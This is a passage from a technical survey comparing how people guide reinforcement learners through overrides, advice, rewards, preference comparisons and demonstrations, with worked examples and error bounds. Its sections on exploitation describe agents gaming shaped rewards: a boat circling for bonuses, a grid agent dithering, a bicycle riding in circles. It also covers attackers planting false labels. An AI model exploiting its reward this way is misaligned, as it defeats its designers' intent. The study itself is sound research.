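# Overrides, action advice, rewards and demonstrations: how ways of guiding reinforcement learners compare

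## Where human guidance enters a learning agent, and how to compare the entry points

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a game, a road or a conversation, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes its behaviour to collect more of that score over time. The method has produced strong board-game players and robot controllers, and companies use it to train chat assistants. Without human guidance, an agent learns slowly, and in the physical world some of its trials break things or hurt people. It also learns whatever the score rewards, which may differ from what the designer intended. People therefore guide the agent while it is still learning.

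A person can guide a learning agent by replacing an action it was about to take (an override), suggesting what to do (action advice), scoring or ranking what it has done (evaluative feedback and preference comparison), or showing it how to do the task (a demonstration). Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, give much the same list for the learning phase, and add that people also shape an agent before and after it, when they write the reward function and decide whether the result is fit for use. The comparison here covers guidance given during the learning phase.

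### The learning loop

The standard textbook is Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). At each time step, the agent observes a state s, picks an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The discount factor sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps later is worth 0.81.

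A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. An agent that knew the Q-values of the best policy would only need to pick the highest one in each state. Since it starts without them, it has to estimate them, and Q-learning is the plainest way to do so. After every step it corrects one estimate:

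Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The term in brackets is the difference between what the step now appears to be worth and the old estimate, and the learning rate α sets how much of that difference the agent corrects in one update.

Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, use a small grid world with a goal worth +1, some lava pits worth −200, and no reward or penalty elsewhere. Cell 33 has lava immediately to its right. Suppose an untrained agent is in that cell, with every Q-value at zero, α at 0.5 and γ at 0.9, and that a fall ends the attempt. If the agent steps right, its estimate for that step becomes 0 + 0.5 × (−200 + 0 − 0) = −100. A second fall lowers the estimate to −150.

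The reward for reaching the goal spreads back through the agent's values more slowly. The first time the agent reaches the goal, the value of the last step on its route rises from 0 to 0.5. The value of the step before rises only on a later visit, to 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.225. Most agents also take a random action now and then, because otherwise they would never discover anything better than what they already do. So even an agent whose value for stepping into the lava is −150 will occasionally step into it.

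### A program between the agent and the world

Abel and colleagues wanted a description of human guidance that would fit any learner. They place a program between the agent and its environment. The agent's actions pass through it on their way to the environment, and states and rewards pass through it on their way back. The program can consult a person and change any of the three before passing it on. Combining these changes yields seven families of guidance.

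An override changes the agent's action. Evaluative feedback changes the reward, as does reward shaping, which adds human-supplied reward to what the environment gives. A person can also change the state, for example by training the agent in simulation until they declare it ready. This affects which situations the agent can learn from, but it does not evaluate any particular action.

As its inventors point out, the scheme excludes any method that depends on knowing how the agent learns or represents its task. This rules out action advice in the full sense, because merging a suggestion with the agent's policy requires access to that policy. Demonstrations also fit badly. One of the sample programs lets the person act in the agent's place, but it never calls the agent, so the agent learns nothing. The agent can learn from a demonstration only if somebody feeds the recording to its learning algorithm,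 before or during training.

This leaves four channels: the executed action, the policy, the reward and the training examples. Someone who can't modify an agent's internals can still block its actions and reward it, but they need its builder's help to advise it or train it on examples.

### One lesson, taught four ways

Suppose the agent is in cell 33 and about to step right, into the lava.

In this scheme, an override both blocks the step and penalizes the agent. The program tells the agent that it is still in cell 33 and has received a reward of −200 or worse. With the numbers used above, the agent's estimate for stepping right drops to −100, just as it would after a real fall, but without the fall. The agent learns to avoid the step mostly because of the penalty. If the program blocked the step and reported a reward of zero, the agent would learn only that moving right wastes a turn, and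 would value the move at nine tenths of the best alternative. It would then have little reason to avoid the step once the program stopped intervening.

The program also stores the blocked step so that it can block it again without the person. In a small world, the person can leave once the agent has tried every catastrophic step once. In a large one, a trained classifier has to replace the stored list, and failing to recognise a single dangerous step is enough to cause a disaster. Abel and colleagues tried blocking in Catcher, a simplified version of the video game Pong, after adding a heavy penalty for moving the paddle too fast. They used a program in place of the person. After 400,000 actions, the unprotected agent performed nearly as well as the protected one, but its total return over the whole period was around five times worse.

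Action advice changes the agent's action probabilities. Suppose the agent's policy in cell 33 gives 0.4 to stepping right and 0.2 to each other direction. A person suggests going back up, and the agent treats the suggestion as evidence that puts 0.7 on up and 0.1 on each other direction. One way to combine the two sets of probabilities is to multiply them and rescale the result, as the Advise algorithm does. Up then gets about 0.64 and right about 0.18. The advice more than halves the agent's chance of stepping into the lava, but that chance is still almost one in five.

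A person can punish an action only after the agent has taken it. If they wait until the agent falls, an extra −1 adds nothing useful to the −200. To help, they must punish something earlier, such as the step from cell 34 down into cell 33. But the best route to the goal may run through cell 33, in which case the punishment teaches the agent the wrong lesson. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) makes the general point that a human response always lags behind the action and may refer to one moment or to everything the agent has done lately.

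For a demonstration, the person steers from the start to the goal while the system records each state and the action taken there. Behavioural cloning then trains the policy to predict the person's action from the state. The recording includes no steps into lava. If the route passes through cell 33, the agent learns the right turn there; otherwise, it has no example to follow if it strays into that cell.

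These signals also differ in how much they reveal about the goal. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a robot that should reach a target on a grid without crossing a rug. If a person prefers a route around the rug to one across it, the robot can rule out every reward function under which crossing is good, but it learns nothing about the target, since both routes end there. A demonstration of the route around the rug rules out more, because the person could have gone anywhere and chose to finish at the target.

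*Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) orders forms of teaching by how much control they give the teacher. Evaluative feedback gives the least, and is close to letting the agent explore by itself. Corrections, hints about what to try and explicit instructions come next, and demonstrations give the most. More control takes more effort, since a demonstrator has to perform the task while an adviser only has to talk. *CueLearner* (2025) uses relative feedback, which indicates how an action should change without naming the best one, and is meant as a middle ground.

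### What the person does and where the agent uses it

So far, each kind of signal has entered the agent at its natural place, but it doesn't have to. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, separate the raw measurement, such as a button press at a certain moment, from the translation that turns it into a value attached to some piece of behaviour. The designer chooses the translation, and the person pressing the button may not know which one is in use.

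Suppose a person presses "wrong" once as the agent moves from cell 34 to cell 33. Najar and Chetouani name four places where a system can use that feedback.

- **Reward.** The system adds −1 to the environment's reward and learning proceeds as usual. The press now counts as a consequence of the step, like lava, and can affect the value of earlier steps. In Q-learning praise spreads backwards readily, because the update takes the best next action. One "wrong" does not spread as long as some other action in cell 34 still looks better.
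- **Value.** The system lowers the Q-value of that step directly and treats the press as a complete verdict on it, with no future consequences to add up. Najar and Chetouani report experiments by the researchers Knox and Stone in which human feedback worked better under this reading, with the discount set to zero.
- **Policy.** The system makes the step less probable in that state. It can adjust the policy's parameters, or treat the press as evidence about the best action and multiply probabilities as in the example of advice above.
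- **Decision.** The system removes the step from the agent's options for the moment and changes nothing else. Whatever the agent learns, it learns from the consequences of acting differently.

Value and policy both belong to the policy channel as defined earlier, because a Q-learner derives its policy from its Q-values. Najar and Chetouani's survey excludes demonstrations. In the published systems it lists, instructions about the next action enter at all four places, and evaluative feedback enters at all of them except the decision.

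The same press can also be used as one side of a comparison. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) starts from continuous scores that people gave while watching an agent play. Earlier systems had used such scores as a one-step reward, as an estimate of how much better an action was than the agent's usual behaviour, or as an ordinary reward at each moment. Ji and Chen found that people gave very different scores to similar behaviour, which they attribute to shifting expectations. A viewer who scores clumsy exploration highly early on may penalise it later. They therefore compare scores only within a window of ten, about five seconds, and treat differences below 5% of the scale as ties. They use the resulting pairs to train a reward model, a learned function that predicts human judgements and supplies reward once the person stops giving feedback.

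Researchers disagree about where to draw some of the boundaries. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi divide the field into reward, policy, exploration and value methods. They argue that a system that responds to a "bad" label by removing the action from the available choices is guiding exploration without changing the policy, although other authors classify such methods as policy shaping. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) cites Najar and Chetouani's scheme and classifies guidance that biases exploration as policy shaping. A practical test is whether the agent's Q-values and policy differ from what the same experience would have produced without guidance. If they don't, the input affected only the decision; if they do, it also directly changed what the agent learned. This distinction matters more than the label because it determines whether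 a teacher's mistake continues to affect the agent after the session ends.

### When one act is several kinds of guidance

When a person takes over the controls of a robot or a car, the takeover counts as several kinds of guidance at once. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) presents a method based on this overlap, tested in a driving simulator. The screen shows where the car will go over the next second if it continues as it is, and the person takes over when that path ends in a crash. The human action is an override because it replaces the agent's, and a demonstration because the system stores it for behavioural cloning. The system also records a preference for the human action over the agent's, both in the current state and in the next few states on the predicted path.

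The system assumes that the same correction would suit those predicted states, without asking the person. This assumption holds only for a short distance. In the driving task, performance peaked at four predicted steps and fell when the system predicted further ahead. Still, cloning the person's takeover and deriving preferences from it contribute different information. In tests with a trained neural network in place of the person, the full method reached an 81% success rate, compared with 42% for cloning alone and 4% for preferences alone.

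Jeon and colleagues offer a general account of why one act can carry so much. They model any human signal as a choice from a set of options, with better options exponentially more likely:

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that option c leads to, the sum runs over all the options, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best one. Switching a robot off is then a choice between having it stand still and letting it carry on with its plan. In the lava grid these have rewards of 0 and −200, so a robot that sees the person use the switch should infer that its plan was bad. This inference can fail because nobody observes the set of options the person was choosing from. For example, it is wrong if the person turned the robot off to go to lunch.

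The timing of an intervention is also informative. *MILE* (2025) models a person as more likely to step in when the action they have in mind is worth much more than what they expect of the robot, and less likely when stepping in is burdensome. Under this model, leaving the robot alone is a mild endorsement. A takeover can also be usable guidance even when it is a much less exact demonstration of the task than cloning assumes. *OHP-RL* (2026), which treats takeovers as preferences, tested a variant of its robot experiments in which every takeover only moved the robot away from danger, not towards the desired path. Success dropped to 52%, against 30% for the rival method SILRI.

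When comparing channels, it seems best to classify each way the system uses a human action, but count the action only once. A takeover requires one piece of human effort, however many training signals the system extracts from it, and each signal can fail in its own way.

### Four yardsticks

**Sample efficiency** is the amount of input needed to reach a stated level of performance. A figure for it means little without a unit, and at least three are in use: human time, the number of labels or corrections, and the number of steps the agent takes in its environment. Trained with a real person, the method of Cai and colleagues used 2,900 human-controlled steps out of 10,000, took 12 minutes, and succeeded in 76% of test drives. Behavioural cloning from 20,000 recorded human steps succeeded in none. GAIL, which also imitates recordings, reached 14% using the same 20,000 human steps and a million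 steps of its own.

Even these counts can mislead. The person in the takeover condition had control for 29% of the steps but had to watch all of them. Ji and Chen's windows turn ten scores into 45 comparisons, which adds labels without adding human time. When a neural network stood in for the driver, no human time was used, but the results leave out the 20 million steps used to train that network. Minutes are also an imperfect measure of effort, and Metz and colleagues count mental load separately from time.

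**Tolerance of bad guidance** is measured by how much performance drops as guidance gets worse. Experimenters often describe a teacher by two probabilities. Consistency, C, is the chance that a piece of feedback is correct, and likelihood, L, is the chance that the teacher gives feedback on an action. Over 100 actions, a teacher with C = 0.8 and L = 0.5 gives about 40 correct pieces of feedback and 10 incorrect ones.

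The pattern of the errors matters as much as their rate. If errors are independent, a majority of three judgements on the same action is right about 90% of the time, but if the teacher misunderstands the task, all three judgements will be wrong. The harm also depends on the channel. A mistaken block can close the only safe route for as long as it is in place, while an agent with enough experience of its own can outweigh mistaken advice. Abel and colleagues prove a bound on how much a blocker with roughly correct Q-values can reduce the agent's performance.

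**Openness to exploitation** is the extent to which the learner can gain reward or freedom of action through a flaw in its guidance, without doing what the person wanted. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi cite an agent in a boat race that circled to hit bonus targets instead of finishing the course. A simpler case can arise in the lava grid. Suppose a person gives +0.5 for every step towards the goal and nothing for steps away, and the agent starts three moves from the goal. Walking straight there is worth about 2.2 after discounting. Stepping forward and back forever is worth about 2.6, so the better the agent learns, the more likely it is to do that instead of reaching the goal.

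Corruption is a different problem, in which an outsider or a dishonest teacher plants false guidance and the agent may follow it exactly. Replacing every teacher with an honest one would end corruption but would not help the dithering agent. For measurement, corruption belongs with bad guidance, as the case in which somebody chooses the errors to do the most harm. A teacher who is wrong at random 5% of the time and an attacker who controls 5% of the labels have the same C, but there is little reason to expect the same result.

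**Auditability** is the degree to which a later reader can reconstruct who guided what, when, and with what effect. In the scheme of Abel and colleagues, a blocked agent observes a large penalty and an unchanged position, both of which the environment could have produced. The agent's memory therefore cannot show that a person intervened. Only the program between the agent and the environment can keep a record of overrides, and only if someone has made it log the proposed action beside the executed one.

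Rewards lose their origin in a similar way. If a system stores only the sum of environment and human rewards, an entry of −201 could be a lava penalty plus a human "wrong", or a human −201 with no lava. Anyone can replay recorded demonstrations, but the recording alone does not show how much a given example changed the policy. The distinction between measurement and translation suggests that every channel should store at least the raw signal, its author and time, and the version of the rule that turned it into training data. Without the rule, an auditor can see that somebody pressed "wrong" but not whether the agent treated it as a punishment, a judgment or one side of a comparison.

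## Proofs about how much guidance is needed and what mistakes cost

Researchers have done a good deal of mathematical work on two of the four yardsticks, sample efficiency and tolerance of bad guidance. A theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions, including the worst one. Most of the figures below are therefore upper bounds on the damage from bad guidance or on the number of guidance signals needed, and results on a typical task may be much better.

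### What one signal can carry

Information theory limits how much each piece of guidance can convey. One bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If exactly one of n actions is best, naming it conveys at most log₂(n) bits. A right-or-wrong label or a comparison between two pieces of behaviour conveys at most one bit. In the lava grid, which has four directions, a suggested direction conveys 2 bits to an agent that has no idea where to go. A label on a random step conveys about 0.8 bits on average, because "wrong" still leaves three candidates. With a hundred actions, the suggestion conveys about 6.6 bits and the label about 0.08.

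Mistakes widen the relative gap between the information in a label and in a suggested direction. A label from a teacher with a consistency of 0.8 conveys at most 0.28 bits. If the same teacher suggests a direction instead, and the mistakes are spread evenly over the other three directions, each suggestion conveys up to 0.96 bits.

However, counting bits does not settle which channel is most efficient, because a signal's value depends on whether the agent would otherwise make a mistake in the state it concerns, and on how much reward the mistake would lose. A ten-step demonstration in the grid can carry 20 bits, but they all concern cells on the demonstrator's route, and the person has to make ten moves to supply them. Blocking the step from cell 33 into the lava conveys at most one bit but saves the agent 200 points.

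### Overrides by a person with approximate judgement

Abel and colleagues worked out how accurate a person's judgement must be for blocking to be safe. Q*(s, a) is the true value of taking action a in state s if the agent acts perfectly afterwards, and Q_H(s, a) is the person's estimate of that value. Every estimate is assumed to be within β of the true value. (This β is a margin of error, unlike the earlier β, which measured a person's reliability.) The person blocks every action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate in that state.

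The best action a* then always survives. The person underrates it by at most β and overrates any rival a by at most β, so

Q_H(a*) ≥ Q*(a*) − β ≥ Q*(a) − β ≥ Q_H(a) − 2β.

Every other action that survives is within 4β of the best:

Q*(a) ≥ Q_H(a) − β ≥ Q_H(a*) − 3β ≥ Q*(a*) − 4β.

Suppose β is 1 and three actions have true values of 10, 7 and 5, which the person estimates at 9, 8 and 4. The cut-off is 9 − 2 = 7, so the person blocks the third action and allows the other two. The second action's true value is 3 below the best, within the limit of 4. An action with a true value of 6, exactly at the limit, would also be allowed if the person estimated it at 7.

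The rule only works if people know how large their errors can be. For example, a person might estimate two actions worth 10 and 9.5 at 9 and 10.5, an error of 1 each. If they believe their errors never exceed 0.5, they will block every action they estimate below 9.5, including the best one. The estimates must also cover the whole future. Abel and colleagues mention a fast car, which has to be stopped well before an obstacle because braking at the last second no longer helps. A person who looks only a second ahead may judge most steps accurately and still be badly wrong about the step at which the car needs to brake.

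Abel and colleagues also state that the agent's total value never falls more than 4β below optimal. This is too strong. Their proof limits the loss from one action followed by perfect play, whereas a learning agent may choose badly at every step. It can lose up to 4β each time, and with discounting the losses add up to

4β + γ·4β + γ²·4β + … = 4β / (1 − γ).

An agent can reach this limit in a world with a single state. Suppose action A gives a reward of 4 per step, action B gives none, and γ is 0.9. Always choosing A has a value of 40, and choosing B once before switching to A has a value of 36. If β is 1, the person may estimate these values as 39 and 37, so the rule allows B. An agent that always chooses B gets no reward and falls 40 short of optimal, rather than the 4 it would lose by choosing B once.

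This kind of blocking prevents single disastrous steps but does little about an agent that constantly makes small mistakes. At γ = 0.99, the upper bound is 400β. The best action remains available, though, so an agent that keeps learning can still reach the best policy. The same is true under potential-based shaping, which adds rewards without changing the best policy.

### How a demonstrator's absence adds up

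Behavioural cloning trains a policy on states that the demonstrator visited. Suppose the trained policy departs from the demonstrator's choice in a share ε of those states, the task lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. At every step there is a chance of about ε that the agent makes its first mistake. In the worst case, that mistake takes it somewhere the demonstrator never went, and it pays the full cost from then on. A first mistake at step t therefore costs T − t + 1, and the sum over all steps is about

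ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

The number of wasted steps grows with the square of the task's length. For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the sum is 50.5 steps. This is an overcount, because a run can have only one first mistake. If mistakes are independent, the agent wastes 37 of its 100 steps on average. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general ceiling as εT² and credit it to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. In this example the ceiling is 100, which guarantees nothing because the run has only 100 steps to waste.

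Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In the first round, the demonstrator performs the task and the system trains a policy on the recording. In later rounds, the current policy acts, the demonstrator names the action they would have taken in each state the policy reached, and the system retrains on everything collected so far. This gives the system examples of what to do after its own mistakes.

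We can see why this helps by letting the learner act for the first t steps and the demonstrator finish the task. As t rises from 0 to T, control passes from the demonstrator to the learner one step at a time. Each added step does harm only if the learner disagrees with the demonstrator there, which happens with probability ε. The harm is then at most u, the most that one wrong action can do when the demonstrator handles everything after it. The total expected harm over T steps is therefore at most uεT, which is 1 when T = 100, ε = 0.01 and u = 1.

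DAgger's advantage over cloning depends heavily on u, which is small if the demonstrator can recover from the learner's mistake within a few steps. If one wrong turn sends a car over a cliff, u is close to T and the advantage disappears. The two values of ε are also not quite comparable, because ε measures errors on the demonstrator's states in cloning but on the states the learner reaches in DAgger, which can be stranger and harder to fit.

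The guarantee also requires a lot of labelling. With a few runs per round, the proof by Ross and colleagues requires on the order of T² rounds, or 10,000 for a 100-step task (ignoring constants), although they expect that a finer analysis could reduce this to about T. In each round, the person has to label states while somebody else is steering, and robot systems often collect takeovers instead.

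### When recordings are enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that long tasks do not always need an expert who stays available, which had been the usual conclusion from this work for more than a decade. Older analyses scored a cloned policy during training by the share of steps where it disagreed with the demonstrator. Foster and colleagues instead use the logarithmic loss, which equals log(1/p) when the policy gives probability p to the demonstrator's action. Language models already train on this loss.

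If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state, then with probability 1 − δ the learner's shortfall after n demonstrations is at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

R is the most reward a whole run can earn, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses from. The length of the task, T, does not appear in the bound. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.14, whether the task lasts 100 steps or 10,000. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T, as it does with DAgger.

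The proof uses whole runs instead of single steps. The learner and demonstrator pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree during a run is the same whichever of them is acting, and it can be estimated from recordings of the demonstrator. A run in which they never disagree loses no reward, and any other run loses at most R. In the example with T = 100 and an error on 1% of steps, they disagree in 63% of runs. The quadratic bound is correct for such a learner, but enough demonstrations with the right loss produce a better learner.

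Online labelling cannot always improve on this. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which any method loses on the order of T/n, even if the expert labels the learner's own states and u is only 1. The quadratic dependence on T returns if the learner fits a separate policy for each step, because log|Π| then grows with T, and DAgger does help in that setting. It also returns in tasks that give rewards at every step if the demonstrator chooses partly at random. Matching such a demonstrator to a given accuracy can take on the order of T² demonstrations, with or without online labels.

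The assumption most likely to fail is that the candidate policies include the demonstrator's own. A person teaching a robot often sees things that the robot's camera misses, and when that happens, no policy available to the robot can copy the person exactly. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) examines learners that see less than their expert. Errors compounded strongly with the length of the task under behavioural cloning, and more weakly under DAgger. Cloning errors had compounded little on similar tasks where an exact copy was possible, so the paper suggests that the learner's inability to copy the expert exactly may matter more than a shortage of examples.

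Continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint, are another exception. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that for the benign result to hold here, the learner would have to match the expert more exactly than is feasible. It cites a proof by Simchowitz and colleagues that with continuous actions, errors can grow exponentially and no change to the learning procedure prevents this. That leaves changing what the learner predicts, for instance several actions at a time, or changing how people collect the data.

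### When the demonstrator makes mistakes

These bounds compare the learner with the demonstrator, mistakes included. Someone who teaches a task usually wants the agent to do what they meant. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, model a demonstrator who slips with probability η at each step and ask what it takes to match the version who never slips. From recordings alone, the number of demonstrations can grow in proportion to (1 − η)^−(T+2), even if the learner knows η and the pattern of the slips. For a task of 100 steps this gives:

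| Slips per step | Recordings with no slip | Factor on demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 2.8 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 190 |
| 10% | 0.003% | 46,000 |

The middle column shows what is probably the reason. In the worst case, a single mistake takes the demonstrator off the intended path for good, so only flawless recordings show what to do near the end. This becomes a problem when η exceeds roughly 1/T. A demonstrator who is right 95% of the time (η = 0.05) is a good teacher for a ten-step task but a poor one for a hundred-step task.

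If the expert instead labels states that the learner reaches, the number of rounds no longer grows exponentially. In general it grows at most with T², and for an expert with one intended action per state it need not grow with T at all. Sriraman and colleagues prove the second result without assuming that the learner knows the slips, provided that η(1 + ρ) is below 1, where ρ is the largest share of the slips that falls on any one action. This means that the intended action must remain more common than any particular mistake. If an expert makes the same mistake more than half the time in some state, the learner will learn that mistake, and more labels will reinforce it.

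They also trained small language models to add 31 numbers modulo 7, with another model as the expert. With a clean expert, models trained by cloning learned fastest. They then corrupted each of the expert's tokens with probability 0.2 and, after the first error, corrupted every later token. Models trained with the methods built on their theory reached perfect accuracy. Those trained by cloning, or by two standard methods that also query the expert online, learned nothing in over a million interactions, so asking about the learner's own states was not enough by itself. In the successful methods, the learner always took its most probable action while collecting labels, which kept its own random errors out of the data.

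### What comparisons reveal about a reward

A comparison contains less information than a pair of scores, since anyone who has the scores can work out the comparison. To go the other way, a system needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

This is the choice formula of Jeon and colleagues with two options and a reliability of 1. Two equally good runs are each chosen half the time. A run that is better by 1 is chosen 73% of the time, and one that is better by 2 is chosen 88% of the time.

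Only the difference in reward enters the formula. Adding 10 to every run's reward does not change any answer, so comparisons identify a reward at best up to a constant, which does not affect which policy is best. The learner can recover the size of a difference only because people are inconsistent. If they choose one run over another 73% of the time, the formula implies a reward gap of 1. A person who always picks the better run reveals only the order of the runs.

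*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023), which studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), gives an example in which knowing the order of a person's preferences is not enough to choose the best action. The person always prefers the first of three outcomes to the second, and the second to the third. The agent can take the second outcome for certain or gamble, with even chances of the first and the third. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 are consistent with these preferences and make the gamble worth −0.25, so the agent should take the second outcome. Rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5 are also consistent with them, but make the gamble worth 0.25, so the agent should gamble. More comparisons of the same three outcomes cannot show which set of rewards is correct.

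Noisy answers help only if the learner knows the curve that connects reward to choice. In a second example, the first outcome beats the second 70% of the time, the second beats the third 80% of the time, and the first beats the third 90.3% of the time. The Bradley-Terry curve explains these figures with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A curve made of straight lines explains them with 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Given a gamble with a 61% chance of the first outcome and a 39% chance of the third, the agent should refuse under the first set of rewards and accept under the second. (The published proof has the two chances the other way round, which makes refusing best in both cases.)

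Later papers proved general impossibility results about this weakness. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) show in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that even unlimited, noise-free comparisons collected during training can fail to produce an approximately optimal policy. They argue that this limitation mostly suppresses robust strategies, including reasoning habits such as backtracking, and that people should give scores. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no method using only the direction of each preference can always pick the most preferred model among those it can train. A model that improves on one question may get worse on another, and separate comparisons on each question do not show which change matters more.

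Whether comparisons are enough therefore depends on how well people's inconsistency can substitute for a measurement of preference strength, which is a demanding requirement. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites work by Knox and colleagues that adds a further complication. The reward is easier to identify if people judge how far each piece of behaviour falls short of the best available than if they add up the reward it collected, so the learner also needs to know which of these people are doing.

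### How many comparisons, and what wrong ones cost

Wang and colleagues prove that preference learning reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning if the curve is known and never goes flat. They put an interface between the person and a standard algorithm. The interface keeps every reward function that still fits the person's answers. When the algorithm needs the reward of a run, the interface checks how much more or less reward those functions give the run than one fixed reference run. If the differences are nearly the same, it returns that figure without consulting the person. Otherwise, the person compares the run with the reference many times, and the interface converts the run's share of wins into a difference in reward and discards the functions that no longer fit.

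The algorithm needs no more experience of the environment than it would with a true reward. The number of questions to the person is at most on the order of

d² / (α² g²),

where d measures how complex the set of possible rewards is, α is the smallest slope of the curve, and g is the error in reward that the algorithm can tolerate.

A method that needs no more experience can still need a lot of human work. In a small world with separate values for each state and action, the bound on questions is |S||A|/(α²T) times the bound on episodes, for |S| states, |A| actions and T steps per episode. With 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and α = 0.2, that is 200 questions per episode, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound can be far larger when people compare whole runs. If two runs differ by 10 in total reward, α falls to about 0.000045, the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at that gap, and 1/α²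 is nearly 500 million. Nearly everyone prefers the better of two such runs, so the answers reveal almost nothing about the size of the gap. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a finer analysis would remove this very large factor.

The bound also assumes that repeated answers to the same question are independent, but a person who remembers their earlier answers won't give independent ones. Choosing better questions can also save effort. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the statistics of experimental design to select informative pairs in batches, and prove that their method still learns a good policy. In their tests, it was competitive with learning from the true reward after a few questions.

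Some preferences fit no reward. For example, a person may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In such cases, Wang and colleagues aim for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. If each of the three options beats the next by the same margin, this policy chooses among them at random.

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the sharpest result so far on wrong answers. In each of K episodes, each of M sources compares the agent's run with a reference run. A source's chance of preferring the agent's run may differ from an ideal judge's in every episode, but for any one source these differences sum to at most ω over the K episodes. The best achievable total loss is on the order of √(K/M) + ω.

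With 10,000 episodes, 4 sources and ω = 20, this gives 50 + 20 = 70. Using 16 sources halves the first term, which comes from chance errors, but doesn't change the second, which comes from bias. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which a method that pools all labels as if they were unbiased loses far more, on the order of ω√K, here 2,000. Their own method avoids this by giving comparisons different weights. A total deviation of 20 is small, however, corresponding to an average error of 0.002 in each probability. A source that is off by 0.1 in every episode has an ω of 1,000, and the loss then grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

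### Comparisons against demonstrations and corrections

In July 2026, Larian, Lin and colleagues, in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, presented three propositions according to which unlimited comparisons leave less ambiguity about the reward than unlimited demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the distance to the goal and contact with lava. Each piece of feedback rules out some of the possible weights, and they measure ambiguity by the volume of the set of weights that remain.

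The proof relies on the fact that demonstrations, corrections and emergency stops can all be expressed as comparisons between pairs of paths. An optimal demonstration shows that one path is at least as good as every other path from the same start. A correction shows that the corrected path is better than the original, and an emergency stop shows that halting is better than continuing. A person who makes every possible comparison therefore provides all the information in these other kinds of feedback, and any additional comparisons can only shrink the remaining volume further.

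The claim that comparisons reduce the ambiguity further is largely an assumption, because the appendix postulates that at least one comparison adds information that the other kind of feedback does not imply. For corrections, whether this holds depends on which paths the person may compare. Larian and colleagues let people compare any two paths, even from different starting points, while a correction must begin where the original path did. In a task with a single starting point, unlimited corrections and unlimited comparisons leave exactly the same ambiguity.

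The proof also requires the outcome of every action to be certain, as in the grids that Larian and colleagues use for their experiments. In the gamble described above, a single demonstration of the safe choice shows that the second outcome is worth at least the average of the other two. No number of noise-free comparisons between outcomes can establish that.

The answers must also be free of error and unlimited in number. With a budget of five queries, the order reverses. In the grid that Larian and colleagues examined, demonstrations left the least ambiguity and emergency stops the most, and comparisons needed 15 to 20 queries to match demonstrations. This is consistent with the fact that five comparisons convey at most five bits. It also reflects how queries are counted, since a whole demonstration counts as one query however many moves the person makes.

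Larian and colleagues prove one limit on every kind of feedback. If no path in the training grid touches lava, no feedback given there can reveal how bad lava is, and the learned reward may fail in a grid that has some. Even when lava is present, the feedback has to concern it. When they drew queries at random in their lava grids, emergency stops worked better than comparisons, because people stop an agent just before it steps into lava, whereas two random paths seldom differ in how much lava they touch. When an algorithm chose both the grids and the queries, all four kinds of feedback led to almost no loss on grids the learner had never seen.

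## Proofs about whether the learner will exploit its guidance

A learner can go wrong even when all its guidance is correct, because it maximises total reward, and the behaviour that earns the most may be something nobody wanted. For rewards and overrides, researchers have worked out fairly exactly when this can happen and what prevents it.

### How a bonus for progress creates a loop

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

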